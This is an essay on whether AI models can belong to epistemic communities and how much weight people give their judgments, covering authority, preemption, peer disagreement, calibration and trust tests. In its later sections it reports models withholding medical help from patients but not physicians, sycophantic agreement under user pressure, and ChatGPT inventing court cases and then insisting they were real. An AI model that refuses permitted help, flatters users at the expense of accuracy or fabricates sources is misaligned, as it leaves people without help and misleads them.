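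*Debating the Priority of Human Collegial Relationships* (Bieber and Unruh, 2025) reports Nicholas Carroll's objection that the principle guides action too little to serve as a governance principle, along with his amended version. The warehouse example shows why someone might think so, since the principle does not settle whether to allow the robots. The original article partly answers this objection. It grants that the principle prescribes no particular policy, but points out that it rules out one important argument for artificial colleagues, that they can fully replace human ones. This constrains a company that wants to make that argument, but it does not help a government weigh lonelier workers against cheaper deliveries, and there Carroll seems to be right.

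### What membership requires

Someone could accept all of Bieber and Unruh's argument and still want to admit the model as a member. Members of a scientific field need to criticise and to answer criticism, but there have always been some who offer no comfort to their colleagues.

Marchal and colleagues at Google define an epistemic AI agent as one that can pursue epistemic goals, such as acquiring information and avoiding error, without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the epistemic environment around it. The definition draws on a distinction between narrow epistemic agency, in which an agent changes its own beliefs by reflecting on them, and broad epistemic agency, in which it changes things outside itself, for instance by adding to a shared body of knowledge or altering how people evaluate evidence.

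Marchal and colleagues note that scholars dispute whether AI has agency in the narrow sense. They build on the broad sense because they think effects on people and other agents are what matter for ethics and safety. If the hospital's model only answers questions, it probably falls outside their definition. If it searches for new trials and rewrites the hospital's guidance every night, it is an epistemic AI agent, regardless of its internal workings. Marchal and colleagues expect such agents to take on roles from scientist to archivist. An AI archivist could reorganise a store of knowledge and so affect what later generations can find.

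Quattrociocchi and colleagues instead distinguish epistemic agents from systems that simulate the surface form of agency. They want to preserve institutions in which people can demand reasons and someone takes responsibility for errors. The two groups may need the word "agent" for different purposes. The functional definition helps a hospital decide which systems to watch closely, but it does not settle whether anyone owes those systems a reply or what should happen when they are wrong. Hila describes knowledge as a collective project in which epistemic duties fall on individuals who participate and benefit, and although a model participates, it is hard to say how it benefits.

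In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They argue that people should still do science because one of its indispensable aims is durable, collective human understanding. They then consider the objection that the collective need not be human. If AI systems can explain and criticise scientific claims, perhaps they belong to the community, and their understanding is part of the community's understanding.

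Heidari and Mohseni reply that even if AI systems were members, their understanding would not be human understanding. If a system understood why a drug works and no human did, people could take the drug but could not explain or contest the claims about it. This reply rests on a view about what science is for, so improvements in AI would not weaken it. Someone who thinks that medical research aims at cures, and that understanding is a means to them, will not accept it. Heidari and Mohseni partly accommodate this view by allowing the use of treatments that work for unknown reasons, as general anaesthesia did for more than a century, and by accepting that speed may serve human ends better than understanding in extreme emergencies.

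Heidari and Mohseni's position on membership itself depends much more on the present state of AI. In their view, communities confer both membership and the standing to bear responsibility, and both statuses have changed before. Current AI systems do not answer to professional norms, stake no reputations on their claims, and cannot be sanctioned as community members can, although people can hold their developers to account. Their proposed test for delegating research therefore leaves its direction to accountable humans. But Heidari and Mohseni think it would be hard to deny either status to future systems that could take part in the practices through which scientists answer for their claims.

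Their mention of practices matters because, if a community only had to confer the status, the committee could make the model a member by voting, but this would achieve little.

Their claim about sanctions needs some qualification. Developers penalise wrong answers in training, and this changes a model's behaviour, perhaps more than the fear of disgrace changes some people's. But the developer controls those penalties, not the committee. The committee can only stop using the model itself, and the hospital across town will still use it.

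### Whether a model can share in what a group knows

Hardwig allowed that his five researchers might together know a result that none of them knew alone, and Greco's group agent model extends this idea to groups that include an AI. Whether the AI counts as part of the group depends on what makes a belief or judgment the group's own.

In *On Social Facts* (1989) and later work, Margaret Gilbert argues that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. She rejects the simplest account, the summative view, on which a group believes something when all or most of its members do. Members become jointly committed when each openly shows readiness to commit together with the others. After that, nobody can withdraw alone, and the others have standing to rebuke anyone who acts against the commitment.

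Suppose the medicines committee settles on one drug as its first choice, though two members privately prefer another. If one of them tells a patients' group that the committee's choice is the worse drug, the other members can object that they had all agreed. She can avoid the objection by saying she is speaking only for herself.

A model can produce the words "I agree", but on Gilbert's account it is a party to the commitment only if it can owe the others something and they can rebuke it for letting them down. This requires more than dependability, though a critic could say that it is enough for the model to keep to the decision and point out when it departs from it. People could depend on such a model, but they can also depend on a well-kept diary without being in a position to resent it. Even if the model cannot be a party, the human members can jointly commit themselves to a recommendation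 that the model wrote.

Christian List's work on group agency is more favourable to models. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is an agent if it has goals and representations of the world, and can act on them in an organised way. A group's judgments depend partly on the procedure it uses to form them. Suppose the committee has three voters, including the model, and should recommend a drug only if it works and is safe.

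| Voter | Does it work? | Is it safe? | So recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pharmacist | Yes | No | No |
| Model | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes separately on whether the drug works and whether it is safe, and bases its recommendation on the results, it recommends a drug that two of its three voters would reject. The nurse and the pharmacist disagree about safety, so the model's vote decides that question. The model helps form the group's judgment because its vote counts, whether or not it can have obligations to anyone.

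List applied this approach to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Corporations and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals, and List tentatively argues that AI systems, like corporations, could under certain conditions bear responsibility and hold limited rights without being conscious. He also suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or someone else takes on the liability.

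Comparing models with corporations is useful because it makes the question partly about institutions, not only about minds. A court can fine a corporation because it has a name, a history and a bank account. Current models have nothing comparable of their own. A critic could add that fines work on corporations by worrying the people in them, and that a model contains no people.

*The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026), a master's thesis, argues that models cannot contribute to group understanding at all. It borrows two accounts of group understanding from Kenneth Boyd. On the deflationary account, a group understands something if all or most of its members do. On the inflationary account, a group's understanding does not depend only on its members' understanding.

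DuVall argues against the deflationary option by going through three theories of understanding and finding that models fail each one. The most lenient theory, Soazig Le Bihan's, requires a person to know how to navigate the possibilities around a phenomenon, for example by answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. DuVall grants that models seem able to answer such questions and can probably justify their answers when criticized, but objects that they are merely predicting words.

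DuVall compares a model to the chauffeur in a story about the physicist Max Planck. The chauffeur has heard Planck's lecture so often that he can deliver it perfectly. When a physicist in the audience asks a hard question, the chauffeur says it is so easy that his own chauffeur can answer it, and points to Planck. In DuVall's comparison, the model is like this chauffeur but has also memorised the questions.

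But Le Bihan's theory concerns abilities, and DuVall has nearly granted that models have them. The complaint about predicting words adds a condition about how those abilities arise. Memorising also could not help the chauffeur with a question that nobody had answered before, and a coding agent answers such a question when it finds the fault in a program written that morning.

The more interesting argument, the inflationary one, draws on Boyd's view that a group grasps something if the material is represented somewhere in the group and the members rely on one another for it. The members must share a goal that none could reach alone, and recognise that they need one another to reach it. DuVall imagines a software team in which John is the JavaScript expert, Paul is the Python expert, George is the product manager, and Ringo, a language model, writes the Java. Ringo depends on the others, and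 DuVall is willing to grant it a goal in a minimal sense. But Ringo cannot recognise its dependence, because it has no sense of itself as distinct from the others.

DuVall argues that if recognition were not required, groups would appear everywhere. A man with Alzheimer's disease and the notebook he uses as his memory would form a group that understands. So would a living philosopher and Descartes, since they share the goal of advancing epistemology and need each other to achieve it.

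These examples show that something like recognition is necessary, but not that it has to be conscious. The notebook contains no model of its owner's part in the work, and Descartes had never heard of his future collaborator. An agent differs from both if it keeps track of who is doing what and asks George for a missing specification before it writes any code.

DuVall considers a functionalist reply of this kind and answers that the dependence must matter to the member, so that the member would feel any failure. But another example in the thesis counts against this. Four students who barely know one another each learn a part in a scene from *Romeo and Juliet*, without thinking about whether the others will do well. DuVall still counts them as relying on one another in the required way. Perhaps they care about their marks, or at least could. But then the argument rests on the capacity to care,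 and DuVall would need to explain why a group cannot understand anything without it.

More capable models raise a different problem for the Ringo case. If Ringo could also write the JavaScript and the Python, as current models can, it might not need John and Paul. The group would then fail Boyd's test because its members would no longer depend on one another.

### If models had memory, a record and a stake

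Marchal and colleagues expect future models to remember information over long interactions, perhaps over years. A model with lasting memory could learn together with its colleagues, as Nyholm and Smids require, and keep to a decision the committee made in the spring. It could also build on earlier criticism, as Longino asks of a community. But memory alone would not give the model anything to sacrifice for a colleague, and on Gilbert's account the model would still have to be capable of owing the others something.

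A track record under the model's own name would partly answer Heidari and Mohseni's point about reputation. If the model signed its recommendations for three years and the hospital published how many it later had to reverse, the committee would have better evidence about when to rely on the model. But if the developer replaced the underlying model in the second year and kept the name and the stored notes, it would be unclear whose record this was. A convention could probably settle that, since firms keep their reputations while their staff come and go. The record would still not show that the model had anything to lose, because instruments with nothing at stake, such as thermometers, can also have track records.

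A model might have a stake in being right if its future use depended on its accuracy and it behaved accordingly. This might be enough for Heidari and Mohseni if the model also answered for its claims as scientists do. It would not satisfy DuVall, who requires the model to feel failure, and it would not give the model the inner life that most of Bieber and Unruh's goods need. DuVall accepts, though, that a conscious model could contribute to group understanding. Heidari and Mohseni's view that science aims at human understanding would still hold after all three changes, and Viehoff's worry about strikes would remain as long as the employer controlled the model.

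Having a stake in being right also gives someone a motive to hide mistakes. Hardwig's remark that no institutions are "people-proof" may apply to models as well.

The table lists six things that members of an epistemic community do, and how far current models do them.

| Function | Do current models perform it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | Yes. They summarise, write code and carry out research tasks | Nothing, if making a difference to the work is enough |
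| Criticise | Yes. They find errors and review papers | Nobody owes their objections a reply |
| Be criticised | In part. They can revise a claim within a task | They do not answer for the claim afterwards |
| Learn | In part. They use corrections within a task and notes that someone has stored | Dependable memory from one task to the next |
| Teach | Yes. They explain and tutor | The students must still learn to explain and contest claims themselves |
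| Be sanctioned | No. People can withdraw or retrain a model and penalise its developer | A reputation or anything else of its own that the community could take away |

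## Deciding how much weight to give a model's judgment

Suppose the pharmacist on the medicines committee thinks a patient's rash is a reaction to an antibiotic, but the model's answer is that it is not. She knows the model has been right about cases like this much more often than she has. Whatever the model's standing on the committee, she has to decide what to believe about the rash. She could adopt the model's answer, keep her own, or become less sure of both.

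### What makes a source an authority

An epistemic authority is a source much better placed than oneself to find the truth in some domain. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) stresses that authority is relative to a person, a subject and a time. A grandmother who explains to her grandchild how fish breathe is an authority for the child, even though she is not an expert on fish. If a previously sensible doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as an authority. The gap must also be substantial, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

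Linda Zagzebski's book of the same title (2012) set much of the agenda for this debate. On her account, the pharmacist should take a source as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by working the matter out herself. Jäger prefers definitions that require the source to actually be better placed, since people can misjudge this. One of his definitions also requires an authority to be able and willing to help the person reach her goals, which excludes a brilliant dermatologist who never answers questions.

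It is less clear that a language model can be an authority. On the standard view, authorities know or understand more than other people, which seems to require beliefs. Rico Hauswald argues that AI systems can be authorities in a functional sense. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), his case is that people's relations to AI and to human authorities show similar asymmetries of knowledge, opacity and deference. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi 2025) explains that Hauswald sees three ways to deal with this resemblance: deny that models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority. He chooses the third. For him, the pharmacist defers to the model if she treats its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to believe what they suggest. The outputs must also be reliably related to the truth.

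Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on its age. Hauswald could avoid this by borrowing Jäger's requirement that an authority be able and prepared to help, as long as "prepared" means only that the source responds to questions, which a chatbot does and a tree doesn't. Lange (2025) adopts Jäger's definition in *Epistemic Deference to AI* and thinks some AI systems may well satisfy it.

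Mizrahi argues that language models' outputs deserve no epistemic respect because the models are "bullshit machines", which produce text without regard for the truth. But something with no regard for the truth can still be a good guide to it, as tree rings are. Mizrahi also objects, as Sparrow and Flenady do, that models cannot take responsibility for what they say, but this does not make the answer about the rash any less likely to be right.

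In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini deny that AI systems can be experts, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. According to *New Publication*, a summary of the article from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow AI only a weak authority in certain contexts. They think a hybrid of person and AI can be the real expert and authority, much as in Greco's extended agent model. This plausibly describes a radiologist who has worked with one system for years, but it doesn't help the pharmacist, because the hybrid would consist of her and the model, and their judgments conflict. Understanding may still matter to her indirectly, since a source that understands why drugs cause rashes should handle an unusual case better.

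Philosophers also disagree about comparing AI systems to human experts. Laypeople trust experts whose reasoning they can rarely follow, and some philosophers infer that they may trust an opaque AI system in the same way. *Expertise, Opacity, and Trust in AI Systems* (Boisseau, 2026) rejects the idea that both are "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) replies that the comparison is meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. Majszak and Sartori also think that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

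Boisseau is right that opacity gives nobody a reason to trust a source, since a fraud's reasoning is also opaque to laypeople. The comparison shows at most that opacity does not rule out trust, but this may be all Majszak and Sartori need if a tested record supplies the reason for trust.

### The case for replacing one's own reasons

Zagzebski answers the pharmacist's problem with *preemption*. The fact that an authority believes p is a reason to believe p that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". The pharmacist can still remember that the rash appeared two days after the first dose, but she should stop using this as a reason for her view.

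The main argument for preemption is the track-record argument, which Zagzebski took from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. If the pharmacist always follows the better source, she will make mistakes only as often as it does. If she sometimes overrules it, she will correct a few of its mistakes but also replace some of its right answers with wrong ones. Raz concluded that people can match the authority's performance only by letting its judgment replace theirs altogether.

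Lange calls the same policy towards AI "AI preemptionism" and explains its appeal. In narrow domains, some systems do not get tired, lack certain human biases and improve faster than a person can. Lange adds that they work without social or economic pressures, which is doubtful, because the companies that build them face both. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* makes a broader case against self-reliance. It suggests that distrust of experts comes partly from an entrenched standard that people should use their own critical thinking without restriction.

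Some critics, including Jennifer Lackey, think preemption is never appropriate. Jäger allows it in some cases, such as when a person is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable. If the pharmacist had no idea what caused the rash, she would have little reasoning of her own to replace.

### Objections to preemption

An authority may not have considered everything the other person knows. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński followed him, although the instructor had probably not considered the calculations.

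Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption, reply that if a layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's, the question falls outside the authority's domain. For example, when an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, anyone can look up and check. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose authority over the question even if the layperson saw the comet and so confirmed the prediction.

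Lange thinks AI makes this problem worse. Because a system is right so often, users may assume it has already taken their reasons into account and defer to it uncritically. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who engaged with the reasoning. This result counts against preemption only if the AI was reliably better than its users, since preemptionists recommend deferring only to sources that are.

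Lackey objects that preemption can entrench people in irrational communities. Someone who grows up among extremists will choose extremists as authorities, and under preemption must then set aside any doubts of their own. Jäger notes that this objection works only if an authority is whoever a person judges to be one. If authorities must really be better placed to judge the matter, extremist leaders do not qualify, although this does not help a follower who cannot tell whether a leader qualifies.

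Lange adds that AI systems can influence what their users see and read, so users may never come across the evidence that would change their minds. He also says that AI systems lack the signs that give away an unreliable expert, such as hesitation. His second point is true of a system that prints a single number next to a scan. A language model can express doubt and explain its answer, though the explanation may be just as fluent when the answer is wrong as when it is right.

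Preemption can also deprive people of good grounds for their beliefs. If the pharmacist had sound reasons to suspect the antibiotic, she must stop relying on them, and she may get only a verdict without the reasoning behind it. Colleagues can usually reconstruct at least some of a human specialist's reasoning. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that using AI in high-stakes cases can undermine doctors' knowledge, even though the systems are often very reliable.

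For this patient, an unexplained right answer seems better than a well-reasoned wrong one, as a preemptionist can argue, but the pharmacist will see other patients. Jäger observes that good teachers want pupils to understand where they went wrong, not simply to replace their own reasons with the teacher's verdict. If the pharmacist asks the model why it ruled out the antibiotic and it cites a note that the rash began before the first dose, she can check for the same thing next time.

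### Lange's total evidence view

On the total evidence view, the pharmacist should weigh the model's answer together with her own reasons. Lange's version tells her to defer to a recognised authority by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the model. For example, they may have tested it only on adults, and the patient is a baby.
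- **Signs of unreliability.** There is evidence of bias or recurring errors, such as a habit of missing rashes on dark skin.
- **A conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees with the model.
- **New evidence.** The pharmacist has reasons of her own that the model plausibly did not consider.

Lange argues that this makes human oversight valuable on purely epistemic grounds, because someone has to notice when one of the conditions holds. It also gives specialists a reason to keep up their skills. Lange thinks few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities, since they need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to detect these problems. Narrow medical imaging systems can come close if hospitals test them rigorously.

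The view is closer to preemption than its name suggests. If none of the four conditions holds, the pharmacist just defers. Grundmann, on the other side of the debate, allows laypeople to reject an authority's claim if other authorities disagree with it, or if it contains a logical mistake or conflicts with another field. The main remaining disagreement is about the fourth condition. Lange does not say how strong the new evidence must be, and that depends on how good the pharmacist and the model are.

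### A disagreement in numbers

Suppose that on yes/no questions like this one, the pharmacist is right 60% of the time and the model 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that each is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no. In 100 such cases, they will on average both be right in 54 and both be wrong in 4. The model alone will be right in 36 (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) and the pharmacist alone in 6 (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06). When they disagree, the odds are therefore 6 to 1 that the model is right, a probability of about 86%.

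On both views, she should accept the model's answer here, but the views differ about how confident she should be. If the model's answer replaces all her own reasons, she should be 90% confident whether or not she had agreed with it. If she weighs everything, she should be 86% confident when they disagree and 93% when they agree (54 cases out of 58). The higher figure fits Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's word and a good reason of one's own together support a belief better than the authority's word alone.

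Further evidence can reverse the odds of 6 to 1 in the model's favour. Suppose a nurse tells the pharmacist that the rash faded when the patient stopped the antibiotic and came back with the next dose, and that this was not in the notes the model read. If this pattern occurs in 80% of true reactions and 5% of other cases, it favours the pharmacist's answer by 16 to 1. The odds are then 16 to 6 in her favour, and she has about a 73% chance of being right. But if the nurse's information favours the pharmacist's answer by only 3 to 1, the odds are still 2 to 1 for the model. To keep her answer, the pharmacist needs further evidence that favours it by more than 6 to 1.

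The evidence must be something neither she nor the model has already used. If she used it to form her first opinion, it already contributes to her being right 60% of the time, and she would be counting it twice. If the model used it, the model's answer already reflects it.

Lange's other conditions change the calculation. If the model is right only 65% of the time about babies, the odds in its favour in a disagreement about a baby fall to roughly 5 to 4. Suppose instead that a second source sides with the pharmacist, and that this source is also right 90% of the time, independently of the other two. The odds then become 3 to 2 in her favour.

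Raz's argument was about policies, not single cases. The table shows how many times in 100 cases the pharmacist would be right under each of several policies.

| What she does when she and the model disagree | Cases she gets right |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 60 |
| Tosses a coin | 75 |
| Holds out in 5 of the 6 cases where she is right and 12 of the 36 where she is wrong | 83 |
| Always accepts the model's answer | 90 |
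| Holds out in 5 of the 6 cases where she is right and 3 of the 36 where she is wrong | 92 |
| Holds out exactly when she is right | 96 |

Holding out against the model improves her accuracy only if she is right more often than wrong when she does so. The model is right in six times as many disagreements as she is, so she must be more than six times as likely to hold out when she is right as when she is wrong. Her feeling that she has a decisive reason must meet this standard, like any other evidence.

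So the track-record argument shows only that deferring is better than weighing reasons badly. The two views differ mainly over whether people can tell when their evidence is strong enough to overrule the model. Preemptionists expect people to misjudge this too often, while Lange's view requires that they get it right often enough. That depends on how well people can tell good advice from bad, which experiments can measure.

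The test also gets harder as models improve. If the model were right 99% of the time, the pharmacist would need evidence favouring her answer by more than 66 to 1. Shared errors also make the test harder. If she and the original model were both wrong in 8 cases out of 100 instead of 4, she would be right in only 2 of their 34 disagreements, and the odds against her would be 16 to 1.

### When the model is a peer

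On some questions the pharmacist and the model may be about equally good. Philosophers call people who are equally good at answering a question epistemic peers, and disagree about what peers should do when they reach different answers. In David Christensen's well-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45.

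On the equal weight view, each friend should give the other's answer as much weight as their own, and so should not favour either until they have checked. The calculation for yes/no questions gives the same result. If two people are each right 75% of the time, each is the only one right in 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%, of cases, so when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. This holds for any level of accuracy the two people share.

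Defenders of steadfast views, such as Thomas Kelly in his early work, think a person can sometimes reasonably keep their belief despite a disagreement. If one friend added correctly and the other made a mistake, the first has better grounds for their answer, and splitting the difference ignores this advantage. The usual reply is that the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure, so neither can use the advantage without first finding out who has it. The pharmacist has much the same problem, since she too may have better reasons without being able to tell that they are better.

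Even on the equal weight view, people can sometimes keep their answer. If one friend says their share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can safely conclude that this answer is wrong. Likewise, if a model that is usually as good as the pharmacist recommends an absurdly large dose, the pharmacist can reject it.

Adam Elga defines a peer as someone you think would be as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed. A model without beliefs could meet this condition, which concerns only how likely each side is to be right. But similar overall accuracy is not enough to make two sides peers on a particular case. If the pharmacist and the model each judge 80% of rashes correctly, but she does better on rare ones and the model does better on common ones, they may not be peers about any particular rash. A model can also be a peer on one task and far from a peer on another,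 as the uneven results of OpenAI's research agents suggest.

Peers also need roughly the same evidence. If the pharmacist has examined the patient and the model has only read the notes, she should tell it what she saw before she treats their disagreement as one between peers. Lange similarly suggests giving an AI system the reasons it may have missed and asking it for an updated assessment. If the model then agrees with her, its agreement is good evidence that she is right only if it would have kept its original answer when given a bad reason.

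## Testing whether a model can be trusted

The pharmacist can test whether a model changes its answer for bad reasons by giving it bad reasons in cases where she already knows the right answer. But a model could pass this test by never changing its answer, even when its first answer was wrong, so she needs other tests too. Two frameworks from 2026 list what a trustworthy model should do.

### What to test for

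The first of three properties Marchal and colleagues propose is demonstrable competence, the ability to understand and evaluate knowledge in a domain. Developers mostly test this with fixed sets of questions. Marchal and colleagues also want experts to supervise trials on complex tasks, and they want tests of whether a model keeps its knowledge up to date. For example, a model that learns there is a new pope should also revise what it says about the Church's views.

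A model's claims are falsifiable if it presents them in a way that lets someone prove them wrong. When asked, the model should be able to list its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources and state the conditions under which its conclusion would fail. Such a record can still mislead if, for example, it describes every cited trial accurately but omits one that contradicts the conclusion. Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) point out in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* that speakers with something to gain may omit or under-specify information, which makes the reasoning behind a claim hard to audit.

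Epistemically virtuous behaviour includes avoiding false statements, being honest about the limits of one's knowledge and revising beliefs in response to evidence. A team can test a model for this behaviour without settling whether it has beliefs.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask when a particular person has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output in high-stakes work. They set three conditions:

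- **Humility.** The model shows where its competence ends and tells the user what to do about it.
- **Access.** The user can in practice inspect, question and contest the output.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice.** The model does not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are.

A model can fail any of these in ways that ordinary accuracy tests miss. In 2023, ChatGPT invented court cases and then assured a lawyer that they were real, a failure of humility that a test of first answers alone would have missed. Links to sources do not guarantee access. Magesh and colleagues found that three legal research tools that cite sources hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these responses cited a real source that did not support the claim, which a lawyer can discover only by reading the source.

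The benchmark IatroBench illustrates the third problem. It presented 22 medical scenarios to five models, sometimes as a patient's question and sometimes as a physician's. The models gave the physician more complete guidance, even though the clinical facts were the same. In one case, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem received a generic referral. The scenarios involved people who had no doctor to turn to or whom the usual referrals had already failed, which weakens any case for being more careful with patients. An automated grader also rated as harmless 73% of the responses that a physician rated as harmful because they withheld help.

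Karnatak and colleagues argue that all three conditions are necessary, and that a high score on one cannot make up for failing another. This is a good reason to report the scores separately. But reliance may not always require access, since the nurse could rely on a dose from a model with a good record without seeing where it came from. Access matters more when a question is unlike any the hospital has checked.

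The table gives a possible test for each property.

| Property | A test | What passing would leave unshown |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Experts grade its answers to real cases | How it does on rarer cases, or next year's |
| Falsifiability | Ask what would overturn its answer, then supply it and see whether the answer changes | Whether it left out other evidence |
| Virtuous behaviour | Press it to accept a false claim, then give it a good reason to change its mind | How it behaves in longer conversations |
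| Humility | Include questions where none of the options is correct, and ask whether it is sure | Whether users notice its warnings |
| Access | Time a pharmacist checking whether each source supports the claim | Whether the model selected its sources fairly |
| Resistance to epistemic injustice | Ask the same question as a patient and as a doctor, and under different names | How it treats groups that the test left out |

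Users may also misunderstand why a model declines to answer. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a policy research assistant that at first had only about 50 reports to draw on and declined to answer 40–70% of the time. Users concluded that it wasn't very capable. Once it had more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

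### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Calibration is the match between how confident a source is and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state its chance for each. They later excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them. Over about three weeks the model solved nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs.

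| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

On average, the model gave itself a 62% chance of solving a problem, but it solved only 10% of them. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. If you pick one solved and one unsolved problem at random, there is about a 71% chance that the model had given the solved one the higher estimate. A mathematician with time for only a few problems should therefore start with the ones the model rated highest, but shouldn't expect to solve most of them.

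The design probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence somewhat. The model picked problems because it rated its chances highly, which tends to select the ones it overrated. The pharmacist needs a model to judge an answer it has already given, which is a different task from forecasting whether it will find a proof.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured how confident 11 somewhat older models were in their finished answers to questions on science, reading, logic and other subjects. The models' average confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one test, the models estimated a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and gave the probability that the estimate was within a given number of years.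 On average, they gave a 34% chance of being within one year, when the true figure was about 10%, and an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when it was 92%. A team therefore can't correct for overconfidence by subtracting the average gap of nine points from every confidence estimate.

Models that reason step by step before answering did much better on this test. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

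ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result. An answer given with 90% confidence costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence. That person is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing, so a team should look at accuracy and calibration separately.

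A model's stated confidence also depends on how the prompt is worded. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), Xu, Wen and colleagues told three older models to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as people of different races, genders and ages. The models' confidence changed in stereotyped ways, but their accuracy did not. Asking for a confidence estimate first and for the answer in a separate prompt made them less overconfident. A calibration table therefore holds only for the prompt wording used to produce it.

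### How common sycophancy is

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured it in GPT-5.4-mini, with and without instructions about how to behave. Without instructions, the model agreed with the user's stated view 72–80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for a wrong or different one. The model's final accuracy was 60% without instructions, 82% when told to put accuracy before agreement, and 9% when told to put agreement first. On ordinary questions without pressure, all versions were about equally accurate.

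The same instruction made the model less popular. In a study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. Average trust was 3.7 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.3 for the default. Participants also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the tone. A hospital that chose a model by staff satisfaction could end up with the one that gives in more easily.

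*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the more alarming conclusions. Its 1,500 participants faced choices drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money and forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they had talked to the chatbot than if they had not. Those who talked to it also became slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

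Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. A version told to be more sycophantic brought people together less, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. They also compared the default chatbot with 54 other models and found its sycophancy was typical, with no clear trend over time.

The two studies are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants mentioned which way they leaned and then heard something new, while Naveed and Fain's simulated user kept arguing for a particular answer. The second situation is riskier for the pharmacist. She can reduce the risk by asking about the rash before she says what she thinks, and by starting a new conversation if she has already argued with the model.

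### Whether users can filter out wrong answers

An unreliable model can still be a good source for someone who can spot its mistakes. Iizuka shows this with a simple formula. Suppose that a model's statements are true with probability a, and that the user judges any statement correctly with probability b, whether it is true or false. The user believes the statements that seem true and ignores the rest. The probability that a statement the user believes is true is then

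ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

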